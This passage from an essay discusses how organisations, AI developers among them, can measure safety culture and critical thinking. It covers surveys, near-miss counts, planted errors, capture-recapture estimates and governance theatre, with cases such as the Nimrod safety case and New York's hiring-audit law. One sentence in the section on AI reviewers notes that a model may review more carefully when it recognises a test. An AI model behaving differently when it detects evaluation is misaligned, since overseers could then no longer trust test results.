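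The agency's guidance for plants that assess themselves adds two rules. Assessors should analyse the results of each method separately before combining them, so that a good survey score does not influence how they interpret the interviews. They should also describe the culture as they find it before comparing it with what it ought to be. Otherwise they may notice only what is already on their list of desirable traits.

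Suppose such a team visits an AI developer. The company's policy lets any engineer ask for a release to be delayed, and in a survey 85% of staff say they would feel able to do so. In interviews, however, several engineers cannot explain how to make a request. The assessors then attend a launch meeting, where the chair asks for objections with two minutes left. The company has recorded one request in the past year, from someone who has since left. Each of these facts could have an innocent explanation, but together they give the assessors good reason to find out what happened to that person.

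The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommend a similar mix of methods to offshore oil and gas companies because each method has different weaknesses. *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2017) reached the same view after a 2010 study of Norway's national rail administration, in which the questionnaires and interviews gave different results. The administration worked hard to fix the problems, but a follow-up study in 2011 suggested that its remedies had the same organisational weaknesses they were meant to correct. Even an accurate assessment may therefore change little if the organisation manages change badly.

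People behave better during site visits because outsiders are watching, and two teams of assessors may interpret the same meeting differently. Visits are also slow and expensive, so a company cannot repeat them every time it releases a model.

Wasil and colleagues suggest that regulators could require AI developers to provide evidence of their safety culture or to score highly enough in an independent assessment. Requiring evidence is reasonable, but a pass mark would be hard to justify when even the nuclear industry has no established threshold. A pass mark would also give companies a strong reason to coach their staff.

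### Getting honest answers

The people most afraid to speak up are also the most likely to give a false answer, or none at all, to a survey about speaking up. Removing names from the form may not reassure them. In a team of five, a manager can often work out who wrote a comment from its details, and an online form may record the respondent's role, office and length of service. Edmondson had most of her participants put their completed forms in sealed envelopes, which went to her. An AI company could similarly have an outside organisation collect the answers and keep the raw data.

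Many companies do not report survey results for groups below a minimum size, such as five or ten people. This protects individuals but can hide the teams that matter most, for example by combining the answers of four people who test models for dangerous capabilities with those of 60 other researchers. Interviews by an outsider are usually better for a team this small, if the interviewer reports general themes rather than identifiable stories.

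Selective response can distort a survey even when everyone who answers is honest. In the nuclear survey, 48% of the people invited responded. Suppose an AI company had the same response rate and 85% of respondents felt able to raise concerns. The true figure for all the staff invited could be anywhere from 41%, if none of the non-respondents felt able, to 93%, if all of them did. Either extreme is unlikely, but a company that publishes the 85% should also publish the response rate, preferably for each department.

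Coaching is harder to detect. A manager can influence answers without telling anyone to lie, for example by reminding her team that a bad result will bring more inspections, or by holding a cheerful meeting about safety the day before the survey opens. Assessors can check for this by asking about specific events, because someone who has learned to say that concerns are welcome may still struggle to describe the last time anyone raised one.

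In a large organisation, researchers can also protect respondents with randomised response. Each person privately tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer "yes", and those who get tails say truthfully whether they have ever hidden a safety concern. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission, but about 50% of staff will answer "yes" because of the coin. If 60% answer "yes", the other 10 percentage points come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of staff have hidden a concern. The margin of error is about 6 percentage points with 1,000 respondents but nearly 20 with 100, so the technique is too imprecise for a small team.

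### Surveys of staff at AI developers

Little evidence about safety culture at AI developers from surveys, interviews or site visits is public. Some researchers and companies have surveyed the developers' staff, but on other subjects. In 2023 researchers led by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, asked experts what safety practices leading AI companies should adopt. Many of the 51 respondents worked at those companies, and nearly all respondents supported measures such as testing for dangerous capabilities and outside audits. The researchers did not ask whether the respondents' own employers did these things well, or whether staff could safely object when they did not.

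Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 people about how AI was changing their work. The study did not measure safety climate, but it shows that a developer can question its staff in detail and publish what they say, including their worries.

No leading developer appears to have published a safety climate survey with its questions, response rate and results by team. The EU's code of practice suggests anonymous staff surveys, so companies that have signed it may hold such results, but it does not oblige them to publish them. Outsiders therefore cannot compare developers, or check whether a developer's testing staff feel as free to object as its sales staff.

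## Measuring critical thinking by what staff do

A company's records, such as review comments, incident tickets and release decisions, show how many engineers objected to a risky release and what happened next, while a survey can only show how many say they would object. But the number of objections depends on how many problems there were and how readily people spoke up, and a company usually knows neither.

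### Seven measures and what they could mean

Most AI developers could get the measures below from records they already keep. A rise or a fall in any of them has at least one encouraging explanation and at least one worrying one.

| Measure | A rise could mean | A fall could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Objections raised per release | Staff are more willing to object, or the plans are worse | The plans are better, or staff have given up |
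| Share of objections answered by someone with authority | Managers take objections more seriously, or send everyone a stock reply | Managers ignore objections, or trivial ones have swamped them |
| Decisions changed after an objection | Reviewers have more influence, or developers submit more careless plans | Developers fix problems before the review, or reviewers have lost influence |
| Releases delayed over safety | Leaders are more willing to wait, or teams find problems too late | Teams test earlier, or commercial pressure has grown |
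| Overrides of a safety halt | Leaders are under more pressure, or the rule stops too many harmless releases | Leaders respect the rule, or staff have stopped calling halts |
| Near misses reported | Staff report more readily, or the work has become more dangerous | The work is safer, or staff are afraid to report |
| Time to fix a reported problem | Staff neglect repairs, or have moved on to harder problems | Staff repair faults faster, or close tickets without repairing anything |

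NIST's *Measure*, another part of the Playbook, recommends tracking how often software bugs occur, how severe they are, and how long a team takes to respond to and fix them. A company could time its responses to objections in the same way. *Measure* also recommends assessing whether testers have enough independence and standing.

Small choices in how a company calculates these figures can make them misleading. Suppose a team fixes nine faults in two days each and leaves the tenth, the hardest, open for 300 days. The average time for completed repairs is two days because it leaves out the tenth fault, so the company should also report the age of its open faults. A year without overrides means little if nobody called a halt. A company that doubles its releases should expect more objections even if nobody's attitude has changed.

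The measure closest to effective challenge is the share of objections that receive a reasoned answer from someone who could have changed the decision. The company also needs to know how many decisions changed.

In *Culture Indicators*, a guide for company boards from Britain's Institute of Business Ethics, Montagnon (2018) finds it hard to believe that a large group would never need to discipline anyone for breaking its code of ethics, but thinks frequent discipline suggests the code isn't working. He advises boards to compare disciplinary figures with staff turnover, absences and exit interviews, and to look at each division separately.

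### Twelve reports, or 120 hazards

The expected number of reports is the number of hazards multiplied by the chance that staff will report each one. Twelve near-miss reports in three months could therefore mean that staff reported all of 12 hazards, or only one in ten of 120, leaving the company unaware of the other 108.

Trends are just as ambiguous. Suppose the second company reduces its hazards from 120 to 80 and persuades staff to report 30% of them instead of 10%. Both changes are improvements, but reports double from 12 to 24. If a harsh new manager then takes over, hazards might rise to 150 while the share reported falls to 4%. The company would receive six reports, and a director who saw only the totals might think the manager had improved safety.

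### Edmondson's hospital study

Edmondson's finding that better-led hospital teams appeared to make more errors comes from her 1996 study of drug errors. She had expected the opposite, according to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*. She studied eight randomly selected units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential reports from staff. Separately, staff answered a survey about their unit and its nurse manager.

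Detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days across units. Units whose staff rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly had more detected errors, with a correlation of 0.74. The quality of relationships in the unit had the same correlation with detected errors.

Other evidence from the study supported her explanation that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report errors. A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error counts, observed the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit. In the least open unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said her manager had made her feel "on trial". Coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors that investigators knew about only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 with errors that also appeared in the charts. This is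 what one would expect if good managers affected reporting more than they affected the errors themselves.

With only eight units, the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be due to chance. The survey's measure of willingness to report correlated with the error rate at 0.55, which was not statistically significant. Edmondson also accepted that she could not separate actual errors from detected ones, so she did not claim that the open units were safer. Her study is a good reason not to assume that a low error count means few errors, but it does not show that a high count is a good sign.

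Later research often suggests the opposite. *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes* reviews six studies of medication errors, four of which linked better safety attitudes to fewer errors. Several of these relied on nurses' own accounts of how often errors happened, and the nurses may have wanted to look good. A study by Timothy Vogus and Kathleen Sutcliffe, summarised in *Integrating teamwork, clinician occupational well-being and patient safety*, may help explain the conflict. It found that nursing units with stronger everyday safety practices reported fewer errors, but where those practices were weak, units whose nurses trusted their manager reported more. Good practices may reduce the number of errors while trust increases the share that staff report, so the number of reported errors can rise or fall.

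### Checking reports against an independent count

A company can estimate how many problems its staff leave unreported by searching for problems itself and checking which ones staff had reported. The inspector general of the US health department did this with hospitals. Reviewers read the records of 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018 and found 299 cases in which care had harmed a patient. They then asked the hospitals whether they had recorded each case in their own systems, and received answers about 266.

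HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that hospitals had missed 49% of harm events, and the inspectors could not tell whether another 16% had been captured, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Events may go unrecorded for reasons other than fear. In 46% of the missed cases staff did not think the event counted as harm, and in 18% the hospital did not normally record events of that kind. Maxwell (2025), in *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, notes that the missing share was 86% in the inspectors' 2012 report, so hospitals seem to have improved.

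However, hospitals often took no action after recording an event. The inspectors had enough information on 48 of the recorded cases to see what happened next. Hospitals had investigated 17 of them and made improvements after 11.

An AI developer could take a random sample of its agents' activity logs and have an independent team search them for near misses. If the team found 40 and staff had already reported 10 of them, the reporting rate would be about 25%. At that rate, 12 reports would suggest about 48 near misses. This method cannot find a worry that an engineer kept to herself in a meeting, because the logs would not record it.

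Across companies, more reports seem to be a good sign on average. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. According to their summary of an earlier version, *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), a one-standard-deviation increase in use of the system went with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over three years. But the companies that used their systems more were also older and more profitable, and companies with weak governance were less likely to use theirs actively. Good management may therefore explain both the additional reports and the fewer lawsuits.

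### Planted errors

The ambiguity disappears if a company knows how many flaws there were to find. It can plant known flaws in material under review, under agreed rules, and check whether reviewers find and report them.

Suppose a developer plants 20 errors in its safety test reports over a year, and reviewers report 14. The detection rate is 70%, but 20 errors is a small sample. A standard way to calculate the margin of error is the Wilson interval:

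(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the detection rate, *n* is the number of planted errors and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If reviewers find 14 out of 20 errors, the interval runs from about 48% to 85%. If they find 16 the following year, the company cannot tell whether they have improved. With 56 out of 80, the interval would still run from about 59% to 79%.

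The company can also use the result to estimate how many real flaws its reviewers missed. If they found 21 real flaws and caught 70% of the planted ones, there were probably about 30 real flaws in total, so they missed about nine. Using the two ends of the interval instead gives a total between 25 and 44.

This estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. A wrong date is easy to plant and to spot, but it is hard to plant or spot a test that measures the wrong thing. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used data from experiments that dealt with this problem well, by giving NASA software staff documents containing errors that people had made while writing them or had discovered later in development. An AI developer could similarly reuse mistakes from its own past test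 reports.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, each of the three papers used in the trial contained nine major and five minor deliberate errors. Reviewers found an average of about 2.6 to 3 of the nine major errors, depending on the paper. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, examined ten studies of training for peer reviewers and concluded that training may slightly improve their ability to detect errors.

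A journal reviewer usually works alone and risks little by criticising a stranger's paper, but a reviewer inside a company may notice a planted error and decide not to mention it. The organisers should therefore ask those who did not report an error, privately and without penalty, whether they saw it. They should also track what happens after each report. Suppose reviewers report 14 of 20 planted errors, managers answer nine of the reports, and only four lead anyone to reconsider the release. The reviewers' 70% detection rate would then greatly overstate how well the organisation responds to errors.

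The method can do harm if a company runs it carelessly. Someone has to keep a sealed list of the errors and correct them all before anybody relies on the document. If managers use the results to rank individuals, staff will resent the exercise and may warn each other about it. Too many planted errors could lead an engineer to dismiss a real anomaly as another test. Nobody can plant a kind of error they have not imagined, so the method would not have prepared anyone for the leaks at Davis-Besse.

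### Estimating what two reviewers missed

A company can estimate how many flaws reviewers missed, without planting any, by comparing the flaws found by two people who reviewed the same document separately. Biologists developed the method to count animals. They catch, mark and release some, then see how many of the next catch are marked. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, credit researchers at Bell Labs with first applying the method to reviews of software requirements and designs.

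Suppose Ana finds 20 flaws in a test report and Ben finds 15, and ten flaws appear on both lists. Ana found ten of Ben's 15, so she seems to catch about two thirds of all flaws. If her 20 are two thirds of the total, the total is 30:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together they found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different flaws, so there are probably about five more that neither found. The statistician Douglas Chapman's formula, which corrects for small samples, gives a total of (21 × 16 / 11) − 1, or about 29.5. The margin of error is again wide. Even if all the method's assumptions hold, the true total could plausibly be anything from 25, the number already found, to about 36.

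The most doubtful assumption is that the second reviewer is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the first one did. In practice, some flaws are easy for everyone to see. Suppose a report has 40 flaws, 20 obvious and 20 subtle, and each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding each obvious flaw and a 10% chance of finding each subtle one. On average, each will find 18, and 13 will be on both lists. The formula gives 18 × 18 / 13, or about 25. Since the reviewers have found 23 between them, they will think they have missed about two flaws when they have missed 17.

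Reviewers who think alike make the estimate too low for the same reason. If they share training and assumptions, they tend to notice and overlook the same flaws. Two identical lists of 20 would produce an estimate of exactly 20, which implies that the reviewers missed nothing. Conferring before they write their lists has a similar effect. The estimate can also be too high. A statistician and a security engineer may look for different things and have only two flaws in common, so lists of 20 and 15 would give an estimate of 20 × 15 / 2 = 150.

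Briand and colleagues tested the method on the NASA documents, where they knew the true number of errors. The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four reviewers, none of the formulas they tried was accurate enough for practical use. With three reviewers, the formula they recommended typically fell 27% short.

El-Emam and Laitenberger were more optimistic about using two reviewers, although their evidence came from computer simulations. They tested whether the estimate of remaining flaws led to the right decision about reviewing a document again, and Chapman's formula did better than the usual practice of never holding a second review. That practice is risky. Software inspections found only 57% of defects on average, according to a literature review they cite. The two results are compatible, since an estimate can be too low and still be high enough to show that a document needs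 another review. A company should therefore act on an estimate that many flaws remain, but should not be reassured by an estimate of zero.

### When AI does part of the review

A second review by AI is easy to get but may not be independent. If a company runs two copies of one model on the same report, the copies are likely to overlook many of the same flaws. The same applies when a model checks its own work. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an AI audit of specifications written by the same family of models, and lists the shared model family as the key limitation.

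*Context Engineering* (2026) describes a case in which an AI tool caught almost none of its own false citations and arithmetic mistakes, while a separate tool caught almost all of them. The paper also calculates that two independent tools that each find 55% of errors would together find 1 − 0.45², or about 80%. If both tools missed exactly the same errors, the figure would stay at 55%. One practitioner's experience is weak evidence about AI tools in general, but it is a good reason to pair a model with a person or with a model from another developer. Models from different developers may still miss some of the same errors, because they are trained on much of the same text.

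Companies can also test an AI reviewer by planting errors, but the results go out of date quickly. *The role of large language models in the peer-review process* cites a test in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, found seven of 13 errors planted in research papers. Today's models are far more capable, so a company needs to repeat its own test whenever it changes the model. It should also disguise the errors, because a model may review more carefully if it recognises a test.

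AI also makes counts of staff behaviour harder to interpret. If a model removes the simple mistakes first, people will have fewer objections to make, even if they think as critically as before. They may also object less because they assume the model has caught everything. To tell these explanations apart, a company can plant errors after the model has finished, or ask some reviewers to write down their concerns before they see the model's. It should count human and AI objections separately, since a model can produce hundreds in a few minutes.

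### Goodhart's law and quotas for objections

A measure that works while nobody has a reason to manipulate it may stop working once it becomes a target. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described the problem in monetary policy in the 1970s.

Suppose a release committee's five reviewers together raise 50 objections to ten releases in a year, and ten of those objections (20%) lead to changes. The company decides that objections are a sign of critical thinking and requires every reviewer to raise four per release. The next year, the reviewers raise 200 objections to another ten releases. They meet the quota by splitting one concern into three and raising minor points about punctuation, and ten objections (5%) again lead to changes.

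The company then sets a second target, that 20% of objections must lead to a change, and developers respond by accepting 30 corrections to wording. Both figures now look excellent, but the company has made the same ten useful changes as before, and may soon make fewer because its reviewers are busy writing trivial objections. Reviewers used to object mainly because they had found a problem, but now they also object to meet the quota, and the total doesn't distinguish between the two. In Nemeth's experiments on devil's advocates, people thought less productively about assigned objections than about sincere ones, which is another reason to doubt quotas.

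Targets for low numbers can be worse because they reward silence. In an article republished by NAVEX, a company that sells reporting systems, Stubben and Welch's research team says that many executives had a "goal" of zero internal reports. The article points out that a company can easily achieve this by not telling employees that the system exists. Montagnon warns that staff will cover up mistakes if a company punishes breaches of safety rules too harshly, but may conclude that the rules don't matter if it never reacts.

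Setting both a minimum and a maximum does not solve the problem. Some software teams have set a minimum number of defects found to catch careless reviews and a maximum to catch poor documents. Briand and colleagues point out that this tempts reviewers to find a number of defects within the limits, whatever the document's quality.

### Measures that are harder to game together

A company can make its measures harder to manipulate by pairing them so that cheating on one worsens the other. For example, it could count near-miss reports and also check an independent sample of logs to find what share of the near misses in it staff had already reported. A manager who lowered the count by discouraging reports would also lower the share. Staff who filed trivial reports would raise the count without improving the share.

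A company that measures how many planted errors reviewers catch should also count false alarms, because a reviewer could catch every planted error by objecting to every sentence. If it counts repairs, it could also track how often the same fault returns, which would expose a team that closes tickets without fixing anything. It should report delays and overrides together, because leaders can reduce the number of delays by overriding halts.

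The company could ask someone outside the release team to read a random sample of objections and judge how serious each one was, whether the answer dealt with it, and whether any resulting change reduced a risk. This takes more work than counting objections and depends on the reader's judgement, but a competent reader would not mistake 30 corrections to wording for serious objections. The company should not link any of these figures to bonuses, and managers whose work the figures reflect on should not choose the samples or see the list of planted errors.

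## Governance theatre: definition, causes and cases

A company could collect all of these measures honestly, show them to its board every quarter, and still release models as it would have without them. If the board took the measures as proof that the company had its risks under control, reporting them would be governance theatre.

Governance theatre occurs when someone accepts an artefact, such as a policy or an audit report, as evidence that a risk is managed, even though no decision affecting that risk would differ without the artefact. It is an example of what software engineers call an anti-pattern, a common response to a problem that looks sound but reliably works badly, and for which a better response is known.

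### How to apply the definition

Accepting an artefact, in this sense, means no longer asking for other evidence. A regulator who privately doubts a safety report but closes the file has accepted it. A policy that nobody inside or outside the company takes seriously is useless, but it is not theatre, because it reassures no one.

The condition about decisions needs more care, because a genuine test may leave a decision unchanged. A company may test its model for dangerous capabilities, find nothing wrong, and launch on schedule, just as it would have without the test. The test was still not theatre if a bad result would have stopped the launch.

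A certificate can cause the opposite mistake. It changes a decision, because a hospital may refuse to buy software from a company without one. But if the auditor would have issued it whatever she found, the hospital learns nothing about the risk from it. It is therefore best to ask what people would have done if the artefact had contained bad news.

According to Kroll and colleagues, Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test, found that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bond portfolio, and then changed core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed. The original test had worked, but a stress test can't warn of risks if people adjust it until it passes.

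The same artefact can be useful for one risk and theatre for another. BP's injury rates probably guided real decisions about falls and burns. Its managers also treated those rates as evidence about the risk of explosions, even though the rates had almost no bearing on it.

Neither condition depends on motive. The person who writes a document, its auditor and the director who reads it may all be sincere, but each may assume that someone else has examined the danger itself.

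*AI Governance Theater*, a self-published paper, uses "governance theatre" to mean governance that operates separately from real decisions and creates an illusion of oversight. It proposes building binding limits into the systems that make decisions. That would suit the deployment software that publishes a model, but people make many important decisions in meetings, such as how much time to allow for testing.

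### Fraud, security theatre, ethics washing and safetywashing

Fraud requires a deliberate falsehood. A carmaker commits fraud if it programs its engines to run cleanly only when they detect an emissions test. Honestly passing a test that bears no relation to ordinary driving is not fraud, although it may mislead a regulator who relies on the result just as badly. The usual defences against fraud, such as signatures, penalties and checks for forged records, do not help against a document that is truthful but irrelevant.

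The security expert Bruce Schneier uses the term "security theatre" for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. His examples include the National Guard troops posted in American airports after the attacks of September 2001 with no bullets in their guns. Schneier accepted that such measures can be worthwhile when the public is more frightened than it needs to be. That defence rarely applies to governance theatre, because it reassures boards, regulators and customers, who could otherwise have demanded better measures.

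Ethics washing means advertising ethical commitments to improve a company's reputation or delay regulation. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger accused industry of it in 2019, after serving on the European Commission's expert group on AI, arguing that companies were using ethical debates to buy time. The accusation is about motive, and the commitments can be too vague to address any particular risk.

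Safetywashing is presenting other work as progress on safety. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues used the word for AI research after finding that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with models' general ability, so a developer could present a more capable model as a safer one. Governance theatre gives a false impression of how an organisation makes decisions, rather than of its products.

### Four sociological accounts

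Sociologists described most of this long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because outsiders expect a proper organisation to have them. A planning department or a safety committee brings legitimacy, and with it money and support, whether or not it improves the work. These structures often fit badly with what staff have to do each day, so organisations let daily work differ from the formal structure and avoid examining the gap closely, which sociologists call decoupling. In Meyer and Rowan's account, decoupling is not especially wrong, because it lets people satisfy outsiders and still get their work done.

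Kroll and colleagues use this theory to warn that making formal structures and ceremonies more rigid can widen the gap. An engineer who must complete a ten-page form before every minor change may start filling it in afterwards.

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, studied the spread of auditing through British public life in *The Audit Society* (1997). He observed that auditors often examine an organisation's system of controls instead of the activity itself. Organisations respond by making themselves easier to audit, which can mean keeping records that only the auditor uses. Power also observed that after a scandal, people usually conclude that the audit was badly done and ask for more auditing, but seldom ask whether an audit could have found the problem.

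Lauren Edelman's work on American civil rights law explains how courts can come to accept symbols of compliance. The law forbade employers to discriminate but did not make clear how to comply, and enforcement was weak. Many employers created equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which showed that they were paying attention to the law. Edelman found that judges increasingly treated these structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without examining how well they worked. Employers had therefore helped set the standard by which courts judged them. AI developers could do the same under laws that let each company write its own safety framework, if regulators come to treat whatever most companies do as adequate.

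In 2012 Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds of decoupling. In policy-practice decoupling, an organisation does not do what its policy requires. In means-ends decoupling, it does everything the policy requires, but the required work has little to do with the policy's purpose. If an AI company requires two people to review every safety test, a second reviewer who signs without reading is an example of policy-practice decoupling. If both reviewers read every page but the test measures the wrong thing, that is means-ends decoupling.

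Bromley and Powell argued that means-ends decoupling was becoming more common because outsiders had become better at checking whether organisations kept their promises. This suggests that stricter inspection may not end governance theatre. An inspector who checks whether staff follow the policy will catch a reviewer who signs without reading, but will pass reviewers who follow the policy carefully even if it does not improve safety.

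### Why documents multiply

The first cause is that thorough inspection takes time. A regulator with 200 inspector-days a year and 40 companies has five days for each. An inspector asks for a company's policies, risk register and training records because she can read them in two days. To learn whether an engineer could really stop a launch, she would have to interview staff, sit in on meetings and trace past decisions, which could take weeks.

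Companies notice what an inspector asks for. A company with complete records gets a short visit and a good report, and its customers and insurers, who have even less time than the inspector, ask for the same records. The company hires people to produce them. These people are often conscientious, and they suggest further documents to fill the gaps they find. As Goodhart's law predicts, the records become less informative as more depends on them.

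Safety work that leaves little trace goes unrewarded. Suppose two companies each have ten safety staff. One has eight fixing faults and two writing reports, and the other has the reverse. The company with eight writers will look better in any year without an accident, and when disasters are rare, most years pass without one. If the chance of a disaster is 1% a year at the first company and 3% at the second, the chance that neither has one in ten years is 0.99^10 × 0.97^10, or about 67%, so outsiders would probably see no difference in outcomes over a decade.

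The cycle can continue even after an accident, because investigators nearly always find that some document was missing or out of date, and a new document is among the easiest things to recommend. None of this requires anyone to lie or be lazy. Theatre is probably most likely in the management of rare, severe risks, because people seldom have the experience that would show them a document is useless. A company whose website keeps failing, by contrast, soon discovers that its reliability policy doesn't work.

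Another cause of governance theatre is letting organisations choose and pay their own auditors. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants had to hire private auditors of their choice to measure their pollution. The auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year trial with 473 plants. For a random group of plants, auditors were randomly assigned, paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants then cut their pollution.

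Much of what the original auditors reported was false, so the trial is not purely a study of theatre. It does show that a ritual audit can start to affect decisions when the auditor no longer depends on the company. Pollution is easy to remeasure, though, and rechecking a company's safety culture would be far less conclusive.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaked or overflowing fuel had most probably ignited on a hot-air duct. The dangerous arrangement of ducts and fuel had been part of the design for decades.

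The aircraft had a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Between 2001 and 2005, BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, did most of the analysis for a project team at the Ministry of Defence, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes of the loss, and he published the Nimrod Review in October 2009.

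Haddon-Cave's central criticism was that almost everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for some 30 years. The safety case was meant to test that assumption. Because they had already assumed the answer, the work became a paperwork exercise, and they treated unexamined hazards as incomplete paperwork rather than as unresolved safety questions. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", and Haddon-Cave found that it had misled its customer about how much work remained. QinetiQ's staff approved the work without having read the reports. The project team accepted it, and the aircraft continued to fly.

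A long record without a disaster is evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than it seems. Under the statistical rule of three, an event that has not happened in *n* trials could still plausibly have a true rate as high as 3/*n*. A fleet that had flown 300,000 hours without a fatal fire could therefore have a true rate of one in 100,000 hours. The record also has to come from the same kind of use. The RAF added air-to-air refuelling to the Nimrod only in 1982, during the Falklands War, so the aircraft's earlier years provided little evidence about its dangers.

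Boeing made a similar mistake with the 737 MAX, according to Kroll and colleagues. The company argued to regulators that a new subsystem in the aircraft had already performed well in a military tanker. But the subsystem worked differently in the MAX, Boeing did not tell pilots about key differences, and fatal accidents followed.

The Nimrod safety case fits both parts of the definition. Officials accepted it as evidence that they had dealt with the aircraft's hazards, but it changed nothing about the hazard that mattered. The evidence on intent is mixed. Haddon-Cave accused some of those involved of cynicism, and misleading a customer comes close to fraud. But the assumption that the aircraft was safe was sincere and widely held, and it could alone have produced much the same document.

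He thought safety cases could still be useful, and that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. That is easier to say in hindsight, but anyone who inspected that part of the aircraft with fuel leaks in mind could have seen the hazard. He recommended making safety cases shorter, easier to understand and less dependent on outside contractors. He also recommended renaming them "risk cases", which would at least make it harder to start by assuming that the aircraft is safe.

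### What safety audits correct

The Nimrod is a single case, and it was studied because it ended in disaster. In *Audit masquerade*, Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae analysed 327 corrective actions, the tasks that companies take on after ordinary safety audits to fix what the auditor found. Most of the actions repaired the safety management system itself, for example by updating a form or a procedure, and few dealt with serious hazards in the work. The study's subtitle describes audits as providing "comfort rather than treatment".

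Hutchinson works in safety. On The Safety of Work, a podcast about safety research, he said he had become disillusioned by the amount of safety work he had to do, because it wasn't helping. He also described audits as political, with conflicting interests among everyone involved. One of the presenters gave a less political explanation, which was that anyone would find it hard to stay curious enough to notice a weak signal unless something stands out.

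The result supports Power's view that auditors examine the system of control more than the danger. It also fits the findings at BP, where the independent panel was concerned that refinery audits focused on legal compliance and on whether the required management systems existed.

However, a list of corrective actions can give too bleak an impression. A supervisor may fix a missing guard rail while the auditor is still on site, so it never appears in the report. A well-run site may have only paperwork left to correct. Paperwork can also matter a great deal, because an isolation procedure that leaves out one valve can kill the person who follows it. The study had no comparison group of unaudited sites, so it cannot establish whether audits make work safer overall. Its findings do show that a company can close every action from an audit and still have little reason to think it has reduced its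 most serious risks.

### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest thing to a natural experiment in mandatory AI audits. It took effect in July 2023 and covers employers who use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. They must have an independent auditor check each tool for racial and gender bias every year. They must also publish the results on their website and tell candidates that they use the tool.

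The auditor's main figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool passes 60 of 200 men (30%) and 42 of 200 women (21%), the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 has no such threshold. It requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't prohibit them from using the tool, however low the ratio is.

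*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, examined what the law had produced after about four months. The researchers trained 155 students to act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers, for up to half an hour each. They then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask whether they had missed anything. Only 18 employers had published an audit and 13 a notice. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

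Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can know whether the roughly 95% of employers with no published audit were breaking the law. The law applies only if the tool's score is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules a human conclusion. It can therefore cover one employer but not another that uses identical software, and each employer judges for itself whether it is covered. An employer with no published audit might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool doesn't count, or might be hiding a bad result. The public cannot tell which, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit along with a statement that, in its opinion, the tool was not covered.

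The published results were almost all good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors told the same research group in interviews that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that line. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. The fine for not publishing is at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.7 could help someone win a discrimination case worth far more. The tools in the public audits may have been fair, but employers may also have published only the audits they were happy to show.

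Even in the favourable audits, a fifth of the ratios were missing because the group made up less than 2% of the data. The city's rules allow these omissions to avoid unreliable figures. Most of the missing ratios were for indigenous groups. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues concluded from 16 interviews with experts and practitioners that the law had not effectively established an auditing regime, partly because it did not define key terms clearly.

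Published audits remained rare. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected all they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits.

### How the city enforced it

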